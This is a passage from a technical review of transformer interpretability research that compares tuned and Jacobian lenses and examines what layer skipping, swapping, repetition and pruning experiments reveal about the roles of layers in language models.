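"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" identified the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. It then erased each direction from the model's residual stream and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, influence on the lens and influence on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model's output.

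A second test, on Pythia 160M, resample-ablated the part of the residual stream along the ten most influential directions and compared the resulting change in each lens's output with the change in the model's. The two changes were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These results are good evidence that the tuned lens does not merely exploit features that the model does not use, but they do not answer the objection. In the Miles Davis example, erasing the first number would ruin the predictions of both the lens and the model, and changing it from 1 to −1 would change both predictions from "trumpet" to "piano". The lens would pass both tests even though it gave the answer several layers before the model did. The tests show that the lens and the model depend on the same information, but they do not show how far the model has processed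 that information by a given layer.

### A lens built from causal effects

Gurnee and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, built a different readout. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also has one matrix per layer, but they calculate the matrix from the model's own responses instead of fitting it to predict the output. If we slightly change one number in $h_l$, every number in the final stream may change a little. The table of these sensitivities is the Jacobian. The researchers average it over a thousand prompts, over positions $t$ in each prompt, and over the same and all later positions $t'$:

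$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_l) = \text{Norm}(J_l h_l)\,W_U$$

The tuned lens can give a large weight to a feature that merely correlates with the answer, while the Jacobian gives it none if later layers do not respond to it. Averaging the Jacobian over many unrelated texts is meant to keep a representation's general tendency to make the model mention a concept and remove effects specific to one context. For example, a representation of Miles Davis leads to "trumpet" in a text about instruments, but to other words elsewhere. Because the J-lens also includes effects on later positions, it can show words the model might say further on, as well as the next one.

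The team compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the input nor the answer. One prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but it showed word fragments at earlier layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model's layers onwards.

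Across six sets of such prompts, the J-lens recovered the intermediate concept best, and the tuned lens did worse than the plain logit lens. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. The J-lens was also better in causal tests. On prompts that needed several reasoning steps, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses.

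This is the behaviour the objection predicts. The tuned lens is still useful, since it was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token at every depth, while the J-lens was the worst through most of the network. But if "red" first appears in a tuned lens readout at some layer, this shows only that an affine map can predict the answer from that layer, and the model may still be computing the intermediate answer, Mars.

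### Frequent words in the early layers

The same distinction affects a prominent claim about early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models "guess, then refine": early layers predict common words, and later layers replace them with words that fit the context.

One study applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, using passages from English Wikipedia cut off at random points. It grouped the top token at each layer by how frequent that token is in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of that text. In Pythia 6.9B, they made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer but only 33% of the final ones. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent were the top prediction for about 10% of passages in the early layers and roughly 40% at the end.

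Most of the early predictions had changed by the final layer, including about 80% of the first-layer predictions that were among the ten most frequent tokens and nearly all of those outside the top thousand.

The logit lens shows the opposite pattern, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode those layers, and note that the rare group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so noisy predictions would usually be rare tokens. They also recognise that the tuned lens could be creating its own pattern. If the stream contained no usable information about the next word, the lens with the lowest loss would always give the model's average output, and a frequent word would rank first.

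They offer three arguments against this:

- The average probability that the tuned lens gives to each token in the early layers matches its average in the final output, so the lens does not give frequent tokens extra probability overall.
- All the translators train with the same loss, but frequent tokens dominate only in the early layers.
- The researchers retrained the lens for Pythia 6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers, as it had been before.

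The first two arguments are weak. A lens that fell back on average frequencies would also match the final averages, because it is trained to do so. It would also fall back mainly in the early layers, because later streams contain more information about the next word. The retraining is better evidence, since a lens that only learned frequencies from its loss should have given "the" much less probability. But the retraining tested only one word, and a constant that raises the probability of other common words could also raise that of "the" if their unembedding vectors are similar.

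Gurnee and colleagues checked this more directly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and removing its constant vector made its readout almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens therefore predicted the output better at these depths because it added a vector that is the same for every input. If this also holds for Gupta and colleagues' models, the early guesses come largely from the lens. They cannot come entirely from the constant vector, because then the top token would be the same for every passage. Rerunning the frequency count without the constant vectors would show how much of the pattern depends on the residual stream.

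The high rate of revision does not show whether the guesses come from the model or the lens. The ten most frequent tokens together make up a third of the final predictions, so a fixed guess of any one of them would be wrong at least two thirds of the time in either case.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how early different kinds of word reach the top of the lens's ranking. Determiners such as "the" first reached it at around layer 5 in Pythia 6.9B and Llama3-8B, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. The same fallback could explain part of this gap, because a lens that outputs "the" by default will seem to predict it early whenever "the" is the final answer. But the pattern held when the researchers instead recorded the last time a word entered the top ranks.

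The results on facts are harder to explain by word frequency alone. When Pythia 6.9B correctly recalled a three-token name, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Later tokens can be easier to predict because the earlier ones are already in the text, as with "City" after "New York".

They also tested one claim without the lens. On multiple-choice questions, the readouts suggested that the model moves the permitted answers to the top of its ranking by the middle layers, then chooses among them. To check this, they copied the residual stream at the answer position from a sentiment task, where the options are "positive" and "negative", into a run on an exam question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched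 a late one. The layer where this changed matched the lens's estimate in three of the four models. In Llama3-8B the lens's estimate was too late, because words such as "neutral", which was not an option, stayed among the top tokens. The lens can therefore locate a real change in processing, but its estimate needs checking for each model. The patching also doesn't test whether the first few layers guess common words.

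### Where reportable content appears

If the early readouts of the tuned lens come mostly from its constant, it remains unclear what the early layers contain. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to find the depths at which Claude models hold content they can put into words. For example, they asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens readout. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby".

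To check whether these directions matter more for such reports than the rest of the stream, they split the model's vector for a concept into a combination of 16 J-lens directions, which accounted for only 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. They scaled both parts to the same size. Exchanging the J-lens part brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

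The team divides the stack of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three bands, with depth given as a percentage:

| Depth | What the J-lens shows | The team's name for the band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to about 38 | mostly noise | sensory |
| about 38 to 92 | concepts that persist across neighbouring positions | workspace |
| above about 92 | the next token | motor |

In one prompt, the model had to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in successively deeper layers. In the last few layers it switched to "edly", which the model was about to write.

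The name "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in which many brain processes read from a shared store. The researchers take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. Their important claim about what layers do is that the middle layers hold words that are neither the input nor a guess at the next token. This conflicts with the view that every layer simply refines one running prediction. The layers could still do some of this refinement too, because the J-lens directions account for less than 10% of the stream's variance even in the middle band.

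The boundary at 38% comes mainly from statistics of the J-lens, such as how sharply its readouts favour a few words, so the team also looked for the boundary without the lens. They fed the model sentences in which a country's embedding was a blend of two countries' embeddings, and varied the proportions. In early layers, the stream moved smoothly between the two countries as the blend changed. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to one or the other and switched abruptly between them, which suggests that the model's processing changes there.

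This does not show that earlier layers lack reportable content. In the same experiment, the names of unblended countries appeared in the J-lens after only a few layers. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the early readouts may be empty because of a fault in the lens, since its average has to span many more layers from there.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the J-lens favours directions along which small changes grow strongly and coherently as the model processes them. This is a reason to expect the J-lens to miss some directions that the model uses. For example, a direction might raise a word's logit by 2 in half of all contexts and lower it by 2 in the other half. Its average effect would be zero, so the J-lens would miss it, however much the model used it.

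## Skipping, swapping and reordering layers in a running model

A readout at layer 15 doesn't show whether the model needs that layer. Researchers can test this more directly by running a trained model with some of its layers missing or out of order, without retraining it.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a residual network of 54 blocks to classify images, then deleted one block at a time. Accuracy barely changed, except for a modest drop when they deleted one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting any single layer of VGG, an older design without residual connections, reduced accuracy to chance. As they deleted more blocks of the residual network at random, or swapped more random pairs, the error rose smoothly.

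To explain this, they expanded the update rule. For an input $y_0$ and two blocks that add $f_1$ and $f_2$,

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

Information can go through each block or around it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of them. Deleting ten of the 54 leaves about one path in a thousand, yet the error was only around 0.2. An ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, also gets worse smoothly as it loses members. Veit and colleagues concluded that a residual network behaves much like an ensemble of shallower networks. They also estimated that most of the training signal in a 110-layer network comes from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

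The paths are not really separate networks, though, because the blocks are non-linear and closing one path changes what flows along others. Removing any one block also closes half the paths, so counting paths cannot explain the finding that some layers in language models matter far more than others.

### One layer at a time in language models

Lad and colleagues tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which have between 12 and 48 layers. At every depth, they either deleted a layer or swapped two adjacent layers, so that layer 4 ran before layer 3, for example. Using a million tokens of text, they measured the KL divergence between the altered and intact models' outputs, and how often both ranked the same token first.

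They report that the models retained 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. This range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model and spread the output probabilities over many tokens. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little damage, and swapping two layers did less than deleting one. The models were sensitive again at the end, but to different degrees. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some models, while the GPT-2 models kept most of their predictions. Scores on three benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

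A modified model that agrees with the original on 95% of tokens can still produce different long answers. If the changes were independent, a 100-token answer would have only a 0.6% chance of being unchanged. Many changed tokens would be harmless synonyms, but a changed digit would make a calculation wrong.

### The evidence for four stages

This uneven sensitivity led Lad and colleagues to propose their four stages:

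| Stage | Approximate position | Proposed job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detokenization | first few layers | join the pieces of words and names |
| Feature engineering | up to about the middle | work out meanings from context |
| Prediction ensembling | from about the middle | turn those features into candidate next tokens |
| Residual sharpening | last few layers | remove leftover features and settle the probabilities |

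The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls the last stage "residual calibration" and presents the scheme as a hypothesis, whereas the earlier version called the scheme a "framework".

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs, gives some support for the grouping of layers into stages. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, neighbouring layers formed blocks of high similarity. CKA does not show what each group of layers does, so the function of each stage needs its own evidence.

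To look for evidence of detokenization, Lad and colleagues examined where attention heads read from. When the tokenizer splits a long word such as "refurbishments" into pieces, one early head in Pythia 2.8B attends most strongly from the last piece to the first. It shows no such pattern on other token sequences. Averaged over heads, attention to nearby tokens is strongest in early layers and declines with depth. The catastrophic effect of deleting the first layer is weaker evidence of detokenization because they regard that layer as an extension of the embedding. Without it, later layers would receive unfamiliar input whether or not the first layer joined any tokens.

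Csordás and colleagues argue that a falling share of attention on the previous five tokens does not show that models finish integrating context in early layers, because later layers might be gathering context from farther away or from more tokens at once. They add that the contribution of attention relative to the MLPs falls only slightly and gradually with depth. To test whether later layers integrate context, they prefer to skip layers and measure the effect on later tokens.

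The main measurement for feature engineering is a probe that decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "river bank" and "robbed bank". Across model families, the probe's accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks around the middle and then declines. Meanwhile, the entropy of the logit-lens readout stays high. Lad and colleagues take this to mean that the features exist but do not yet affect the prediction. The probe result is good evidence that word meaning becomes easier to decode by the middle layers. The entropy result is weaker evidence, because entropy can also be high when the logit lens fails to decode a layer.

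The evidence for prediction ensembling comes from individual MLP neurons. Each neuron writes a fixed vector scaled by its activation, and multiplying this vector by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's effect on each token's logit. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a few tokens and hardly affects the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers a few. In all 16 models that Lad and colleagues examined (the eight above plus models from the Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families), prediction neurons appear from about the midpoint. They are densest at roughly 85% of the model's depth, and the readout moves towards the final output fastest where their density rises.

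To see whether such neurons work together, the researchers trained probes to tell from neuron activations whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons in GPT-2 XL did better than probes on single neurons, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. However, the probes only answered one yes-or-no question, while the model chooses from its whole vocabulary. The results show that information about the next token is spread over many neurons, but showing that the model combines these neurons as an ensemble would require switching some of them off.

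Residual sharpening is the idea that late layers sharpen the model's prediction. In the final layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLPs' output vectors are longest. Lad and colleagues also tested the idea by running each layer in a block of five twice. Repeating layers in the second half of the model made the final distribution more concentrated than in the intact model, and repeating layers at 80–90% depth also improved some benchmark scores. These results fit the idea, but they don't show that suppression neurons cause the sharpening. Repeating a layer also repeats the output of its prediction neurons, which can concentrate the distribution by raising the logits of the leading tokens.

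### Rearranging the middle of the stack

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed many layers at once. They worked mainly with the 32-layer Llama-2, and scored it on science exam questions (ARC), commonsense completions (HellaSwag), ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande), school maths problems (GSM8K) and word prediction (LAMBADA). They always left the outer layers in place and altered a span in the middle. The table shows each variation for a span of four layers, 14 to 17, ordered from least to most harmful by median score:

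| Variation | What runs between layers 13 and 18 |
| --- | --- |
| Looped parallel | layers 14–17 side by side, with the average output fed back in, for three rounds |
| Random order | for example 16, 14, 17, 15 |
| Reversed | 17, 16, 15, 14 |
| Parallel | layers 14–17 side by side, with one averaged output |
| Skipped | nothing |
| Replaced | 16, 16, 16, 16 |

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one quickly reduced scores to the level of guessing. The other variations degraded performance gradually as the span of affected layers grew. Plots of performance against the share of layers skipped were similar for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama-2, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes of order.

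Under most of these changes, GSM8K and ARC scores fell fastest. In one maths problem, Llama-2 with a few layers run in parallel set up every multiplication correctly but got the products wrong, giving 3 × 16.50 as 50.50 and 3 × 42 as 142. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning tasks depend more on the order of steps within a single pass through the model. One wrong token can also spoil a long written answer in GSM8K, while HellaSwag only requires the model to choose an ending. But ARC is multiple-choice too, so answer length cannot fully explain the drops.

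Sun and colleagues interpret the benefit of looping as a sign that some layers contribute only once others have written something for them to work on. There may be a simpler reason. If $M$ layers with contributions $f_i$ run in parallel on the same stream $h$, their average output is

$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(h)$$

With ten layers, one round adds only a tenth of their combined contributions, so adding the full amount takes about ten rounds. The researchers found that the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, except when nearly the whole model ran in parallel. Adding the contributions instead of averaging them would help separate the two explanations.

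### What tolerance to reordering implies

Llama-2 did better with its middle layers reversed than with them skipped, which supports the view that these layers largely share a coordinate system. Layers that run in the wrong order can only do useful work if the information they need lies in roughly the directions they normally read from. If the reversed layers misread their inputs, their output would be close to noise, and the model should do no better with them than without them. Low damage from reordering would not be enough to show that the layers read their inputs correctly, because a layer that adds very little is harmless wherever it runs.

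Sun and colleagues also found high cosine similarity between the streams at different middle layers, but this is weaker evidence. The stream at layer 20 is the stream at layer 15 plus the contributions of five more layers, so the two will point in similar directions whenever those contributions are small.

Whether order matters is a separate issue from whether two layers do the same job. Suppose layer $A$ runs before layer $B$. Subtracting the swapped result from the normal one gives

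$$\big[B(h + A(h)) - B(h)\big] - \big[A(h + B(h)) - A(h)\big]$$

Each bracket is how much one layer's contribution changes when the other runs first. If neither layer responds to the other, both brackets are zero and the swap changes nothing, even if the layers do different things. On the Miles Davis prompt, $A$ might raise the logit of "trumpet" while $B$ lowers that of "the". Their order makes no difference as long as both rely only on what the layers before the pair wrote. But if $B$ can raise "trumpet" only after $A$ has identified Miles Davis, the swap will make the prediction worse.

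Replacement is a better test of sameness. If a copy of $A$ takes the place of $B$, the result differs from the normal one by

$$B(h + A(h)) - A(h + A(h))$$

This is zero only if both layers write the same vector in that position. Sun and colleagues' copies failed, so the middle layers are not duplicates. The failure does not show how different the layers are, because small differences can accumulate. If layer 15 writes (2, 1) and layer 16 writes (2, −1), together they add (4, 0), but eight copies of layer 16 add (16, −8), where four of each would have added (16, 0). Sun and colleagues saw something like this when they used repeated copies. The stream drifted away from its usual directions, which did not happen when they skipped the layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other in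 five of seven open models, and a row of identical layers would lack such corrections.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared the two tests by measuring the KL divergence after exchanging two layers' positions and after copying one layer over the other, using the larger divergence of the two copying directions. Exchanging never did more damage than copying in any of the models tested. In Pythia models, the gap grew during training. Copying did surprisingly little damage in GPT-2 Medium, where 98 of the 276 pairs of layers had a divergence below 0.10. But a low divergence after copying does not show that the copied layer took over the replaced layer's job if deleting the replaced layer does just as little damage.

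Garcia then used both scores to choose layers to delete and measured the resulting perplexity on Wikipedia text. In Qwen3-8B, choosing by the copying score did several times as much damage as choosing by the exchange score, while in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B the two scores worked equally well. Similarity between representations, as measured by CKA, was a poor guide in Qwen. Deleting the single layer chosen by CKA, layer 7, raised perplexity by 9.6%, while deleting the one chosen by the exchange score, layer 17, raised it by only 2.5%.

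Layers in the same model may tolerate swapping for different reasons. Lad and colleagues swapped layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, then compared each moved layer's output with its own usual output and with that of the layer it replaced. In roughly the first half of the stack, when a layer was moved one place earlier, its MLP's output was closer to the replaced layer's usual output than to its own, which suggests that the two layers do overlapping work. In the second half, MLPs mostly kept producing their own usual output, which was nearly at right angles to their neighbours' output. These later layers seem to do different things that depend little on each other.

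Reusing layers does not necessarily make a model more tolerant of having them swapped either. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) tested models trained to run the same block of layers several times. Swapping layers reduced a fully looped model's performance much more than an ordinary model's, both in word prediction and in keeping track of variables.

### Skipping and repeating layers in newer models

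Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, skipped or repeated every contiguous block of layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and tested it on exam questions from six subject areas. Accuracy collapsed when they skipped or repeated a block that included layers from both before and after layer 6. Skipping layers from about layer 25 onwards made little difference. The readouts of different layers also fell into groups with boundaries at these depths. So a newer model again has distinct early layers, and its remaining layers tolerate such changes better, though its boundaries do not match the four stages neatly.

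Repeating layers 18 to 22 raised Qwen's accuracy. *From Growing to Looping* also reports that repeating four middle layers of a model, without further training, improved performance on simple reasoning tasks. Sun and colleagues, however, found that running Llama-2's middle layers two or three times gave lower scores than the intact model. The gains from repetition are consistent with the damage from replacing layers, because repeating a block leaves all the other layers in place.

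Other work has searched for a separate sequence of layers for each question. Westerhoff and colleagues reproduced this search on six models and, for most questions, found a sequence shorter than the normal one that gave the right answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems that models have many unnecessary layers, because the search checks each attempt against the correct answer, and with enough attempts at a multiple-choice question some will succeed by luck.

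Follow-up tests support this caution. On one benchmark, whether a layer sequence succeeded depended more on the position of the right option than on its content. When a sequence had corrected a wrong answer, undoing a single change usually brought the error back. A small network trained to choose a sequence without seeing the answer came to favor the normal order in every model. In an earlier set-up, such a network helped only by correcting the format of the answers, and one fixed sequence for all questions worked better.

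The effect of skipping several layers also depends on which layers are skipped. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. With eight layers skipped, it kept 94% of its GSM8K score if the selection method avoided consecutive layers, but only 40% if the method allowed them. On a programming benchmark, the figures were 60% and 8%. Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers skipped six to eight layers at even intervals or at random, so spacing alone was not enough. In LLaDA, the layers that could be skipped with the least damage were mostly in the first 40–60% of the stack, whereas in Qwen3-8B they were near the end. Knowing which layers can be skipped in one kind of language model may therefore be of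 little help in predicting which can be skipped in another.

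## Deleting deeper layers and repairing the model by fine-tuning

Skipping layers in a running model can do damage just because the remaining layers receive a residual stream unlike the ones they saw in training. To separate this effect from the loss of the skipped layers' computation, researchers use pruning and healing, in which they delete layers permanently and then briefly fine-tune the shortened model so that the remaining layers can adapt. The shortened model is also smaller and faster, which is why much of this work comes from people who want to compress models.

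In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) used the method to study where models store knowledge. They reasoned that if deleting a layer leaves question-answering scores unchanged, the model does not need that layer's weights to store the knowledge behind the answers.

### Choosing a block by angular distance

If layers $l$ to $l+n-1$ barely change the residual stream, deleting them should do little harm, because layer $l+n$ then receives $h_l$, which is close to its usual input $h_{l+n}$. Gromov and colleagues expected deep layers to be safer to delete than early ones, partly because a change at an early layer passes through every later layer.

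They measured the change as an angular distance:

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

Both vectors come from the last position of a text, the only one that can include information from the whole text. The fraction is their cosine similarity, and the arccosine converts it to an angle. Dividing by $\pi$ gives a scale from 0 (same direction) through 0.5 (right angles) to 1 (opposite directions). A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of 11.5 degrees and a distance of about 0.06, and a cosine of 0.90 to 25.8 degrees and about 0.14.

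The procedure has five steps:

1. Decide how many layers, $n$, to delete.
2. Run the model on sample text and average the distance between the input of layer $l$ and the input of layer $l+n$, for every possible $l$.
3. Find the $l$ with the smallest average distance.
4. Delete layers $l$ to $l+n-1$ and connect the old input of layer $l$ to layer $l+n$.
5. If necessary, heal the model by fine-tuning.

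Suppose we want to delete a block of eight layers from a 32-layer model. If the distance between the inputs to layers 20 and 28 is 0.14, and this is the smallest such distance for any block of eight, we delete layers 20 to 27. Layer 28 then receives the input that used to go to layer 20.

Measuring a whole block can give a different answer from measuring its layers one by one. If two layers each turn the stream by 10 degrees, each has a distance of 0.056. The pair has a distance of 0 if the second layer reverses the first layer's turn, and 0.11 if it turns the stream further in the same direction. The measure also ignores length. A block that doubled the stream's length without turning it would have a distance of 0, but removing it would make later contributions turn the stream more.

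To heal the models after deleting layers, Gromov and colleagues used QLoRA, which freezes the model's weights, stores them at 4-bit precision and trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is called its rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an addition of rank 2 has 16,384 trainable numbers, while the matrix itself has nearly 17 million. The researchers trained additions only in the MLPs, with ranks from 2 to 64, on 164 or 328 million tokens of C4, a collection of web text. Each experiment fitted on a single GPU.

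### Flat scores, then a collapse

They pruned seven models with between 2.7 and 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. Their main tests were MMLU, which has four-option exam questions on many subjects, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage. On MMLU, accuracy stayed nearly flat as they deleted more layers, then fell abruptly to the 25% that guessing would give:

| Models | Share of layers deleted at the collapse |
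| --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B | about 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | about 35% |
| Phi-2 | about 25% |
| Qwen 7B and 14B | about 20% |

Llama-2 70B could lose roughly 40 of its 80 layers before its performance collapsed. BoolQ scores followed the same pattern. Fine-tuning after layer removal, called healing, raised MMLU scores only modestly and delayed the collapse until slightly more layers were removed.

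The smallest distances were mostly between deep layers, while blocks that included the last layer had some of the largest. This suggested the simpler rule of keeping the last layer, deleting backwards from the one before it, and then healing the model. This rule nearly matched the choice by angular distance after healing, but without healing its accuracy soon approached guessing. Deleting random layers or the shallowest ones from Llama-2 7B did clearly worse on MMLU.

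Before healing, the loss on next-token prediction jumped to the level of random guessing at about the point where question-answering scores collapsed. After healing, it rose slowly and steadily as more layers were deleted, with no jump where MMLU scores collapsed. In Llama-2 70B, the steady rise continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone.

Gromov and colleagues leave open why healing removes the jump from the loss but not from the accuracy. The scoring may explain part of the difference. An answer counts as correct whenever the right option beats the others, so its lead can shrink from 3 logits to 0.1 without changing the score, and removing slightly more layers can then make the answer wrong. But for average accuracy to collapse, the right option would have to lose its lead on many questions at about the same point. Larger cuts may also remove a few layers that this kind of question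 depends on.

### Block Influence

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored layers individually. A layer's Block Influence (BI) is

$$\text{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+1}\|}\right]$$

where the average runs over all positions in a sample of text, usually from books. A layer with an average cosine of 0.98 between its input and output has a BI of 0.02, and one with a cosine of 0.90 has a BI of 0.10. Men and colleagues rank the layers and delete those with the lowest scores, which need not be neighbours.

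In practice, the removed layers were usually deep ones. In Llama-2 7B, the method removed nine consecutive layers, 21 to 29 of 32, and in Llama-2 13B it removed layers 26 to 35 of 40. Both choices are close to deleting the deepest layers except the last. The residual stream vector tends to grow longer with depth, so a contribution of a given size changes its direction less.

The last layer is an exception. Deleting it from Llama-2 7B raised perplexity on book text from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its attention sublayer raised perplexity to 7.65, and deleting only its MLP raised it to 12.35. Men and colleagues suggest that the final MLP effectively works as part of the unembedding.

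They compared their method with several others, including LaCo, which merges the weights of similar neighbouring layers. On Llama-2 7B, with about 27% of the parameters removed, the two methods did well on opposite tests:

| Test | Intact | ShortGPT | LaCo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions with four options) | 45.4 | 44.0 | 26.5 |
| XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 15.6 |

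The nine deleted layers would seem almost useless if judged only by MMLU, but necessary for writing if judged only by XSum. Men and colleagues also replaced the deleted layers with small MLPs and trained the model further (their settings list 50 billion training tokens), but its XSum score rose only to 4.9. ShortGPT's deletions did less harm in Llama-2 13B, where they lowered the XSum score from 23.5 to 17.6.

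Perplexity also showed damage that MMLU did not. In a version of Llama-2 7B with compressed weights, deleting nine layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, while the MMLU score barely changed, from 43.2 to 43.4.

The ranking of layers can depend heavily on the sample text. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) calculated BI for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Layers 20, 17 and 21 had the lowest scores on text from books, but layers 2, 3 and 1 had the lowest on competition maths problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking hardly changed. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which the layers that seemed redundant in Llama and Qwen models changed with the calibration objective, the quantity used to judge them. A low score therefore describes how a layer behaves on some kind of text, and may not be a fixed property of the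 layer.

### What multiple-choice scoring leaves out

On tests such as MMLU, researchers often do not let the model write an answer. They compare the probabilities it gives to the listed options and count the highest as its choice. Suppose that B is the right option and that pruning changes the logits as follows:

| Next token | Intact model | Pruned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| A | 2.0 | 1.2 |
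| C | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| the | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Both models score a point because both give B a higher probability than A, C or D. If the pruned model wrote its own answer, it would most likely begin with "the". To score the point, it only has to rate the right option slightly above the others, and the remaining layers may be enough for that. Gupta and colleagues found that models move the permitted answers to the top of the ranking by the middle layers, which is consistent with this.

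Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, tested this by scoring the same MMLU questions in three ways. Two methods compared likelihoods, either of the options or of a continuation of the text, and the third had the model write until it reached an answer. They deleted one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, without fine-tuning to repair the models. With both likelihood methods, accuracy fell mainly when they deleted the earliest layers. When the models had to write, deleting middle and deep layers also lowered accuracy substantially.

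The questions were the same, so the difference must come from the scoring. A model that writes its answer must also keep to the expected format and stop at the right point, and the test may count a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. The difference therefore does not show that the deeper layers do the reasoning the questions need.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between tasks. Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend mainly on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. When Llama-3.1-8B had to find the value for a given key, deleting one of the first few layers lowered its score by up to 80 percentage points, while deleting later layers had almost no effect. On GSM8K, a school maths test, the most harmful deletions lowered the same model's score by 60 points or more, and some of these were in the middle layers. But Song and colleagues scored the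 retrieval test by likelihood, whereas GSM8K requires a written solution. On MathQA, a maths test with listed options, no deletion lowered Llama's score by more than about 8 points, though a low starting score could also limit the drop. Part of the apparent difference between knowledge and reasoning may therefore come from whether the model has to choose an answer or write one.

Scoring cannot explain all the differences between results, though. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2 70B's score on HellaSwag, another multiple-choice test, fell as soon as they deleted any layers. Song and colleagues found that deleting a middle or late layer of Llama-3.1-8B hardly affected HellaSwag. The two studies differ in model, healing and how many layers they delete at once, and losses too small to notice for one layer may add up. When Men and colleagues deleted nine layers from Llama-2 7B, its HellaSwag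 score fell from 71.3 to 53.0. Deleting deep layers evidently lowers scores on some multiple-choice tests, while MMLU scores are unusually robust to it.

Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations for why pruning damaged the loss but not the MMLU score. The deep layers might matter for reasoning, or they might matter whenever a model has to write many tokens before answering. To test this, they had Llama-2 70B write out its reasoning on MMLU. Accuracy again stayed flat over a range of cuts, whereas accuracy on GSM8K fell immediately, and they took this as initial evidence that the deep layers matter for reasoning. But writing out its reasoning had lowered the intact model's accuracy from about 69% to 43%. If the written reasoning did not help the intact model, a pruned model could reason worse without losing much accuracy, so this test provides little evidence about tasks where the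 reasoning matters.

### Arithmetic and long reasoning

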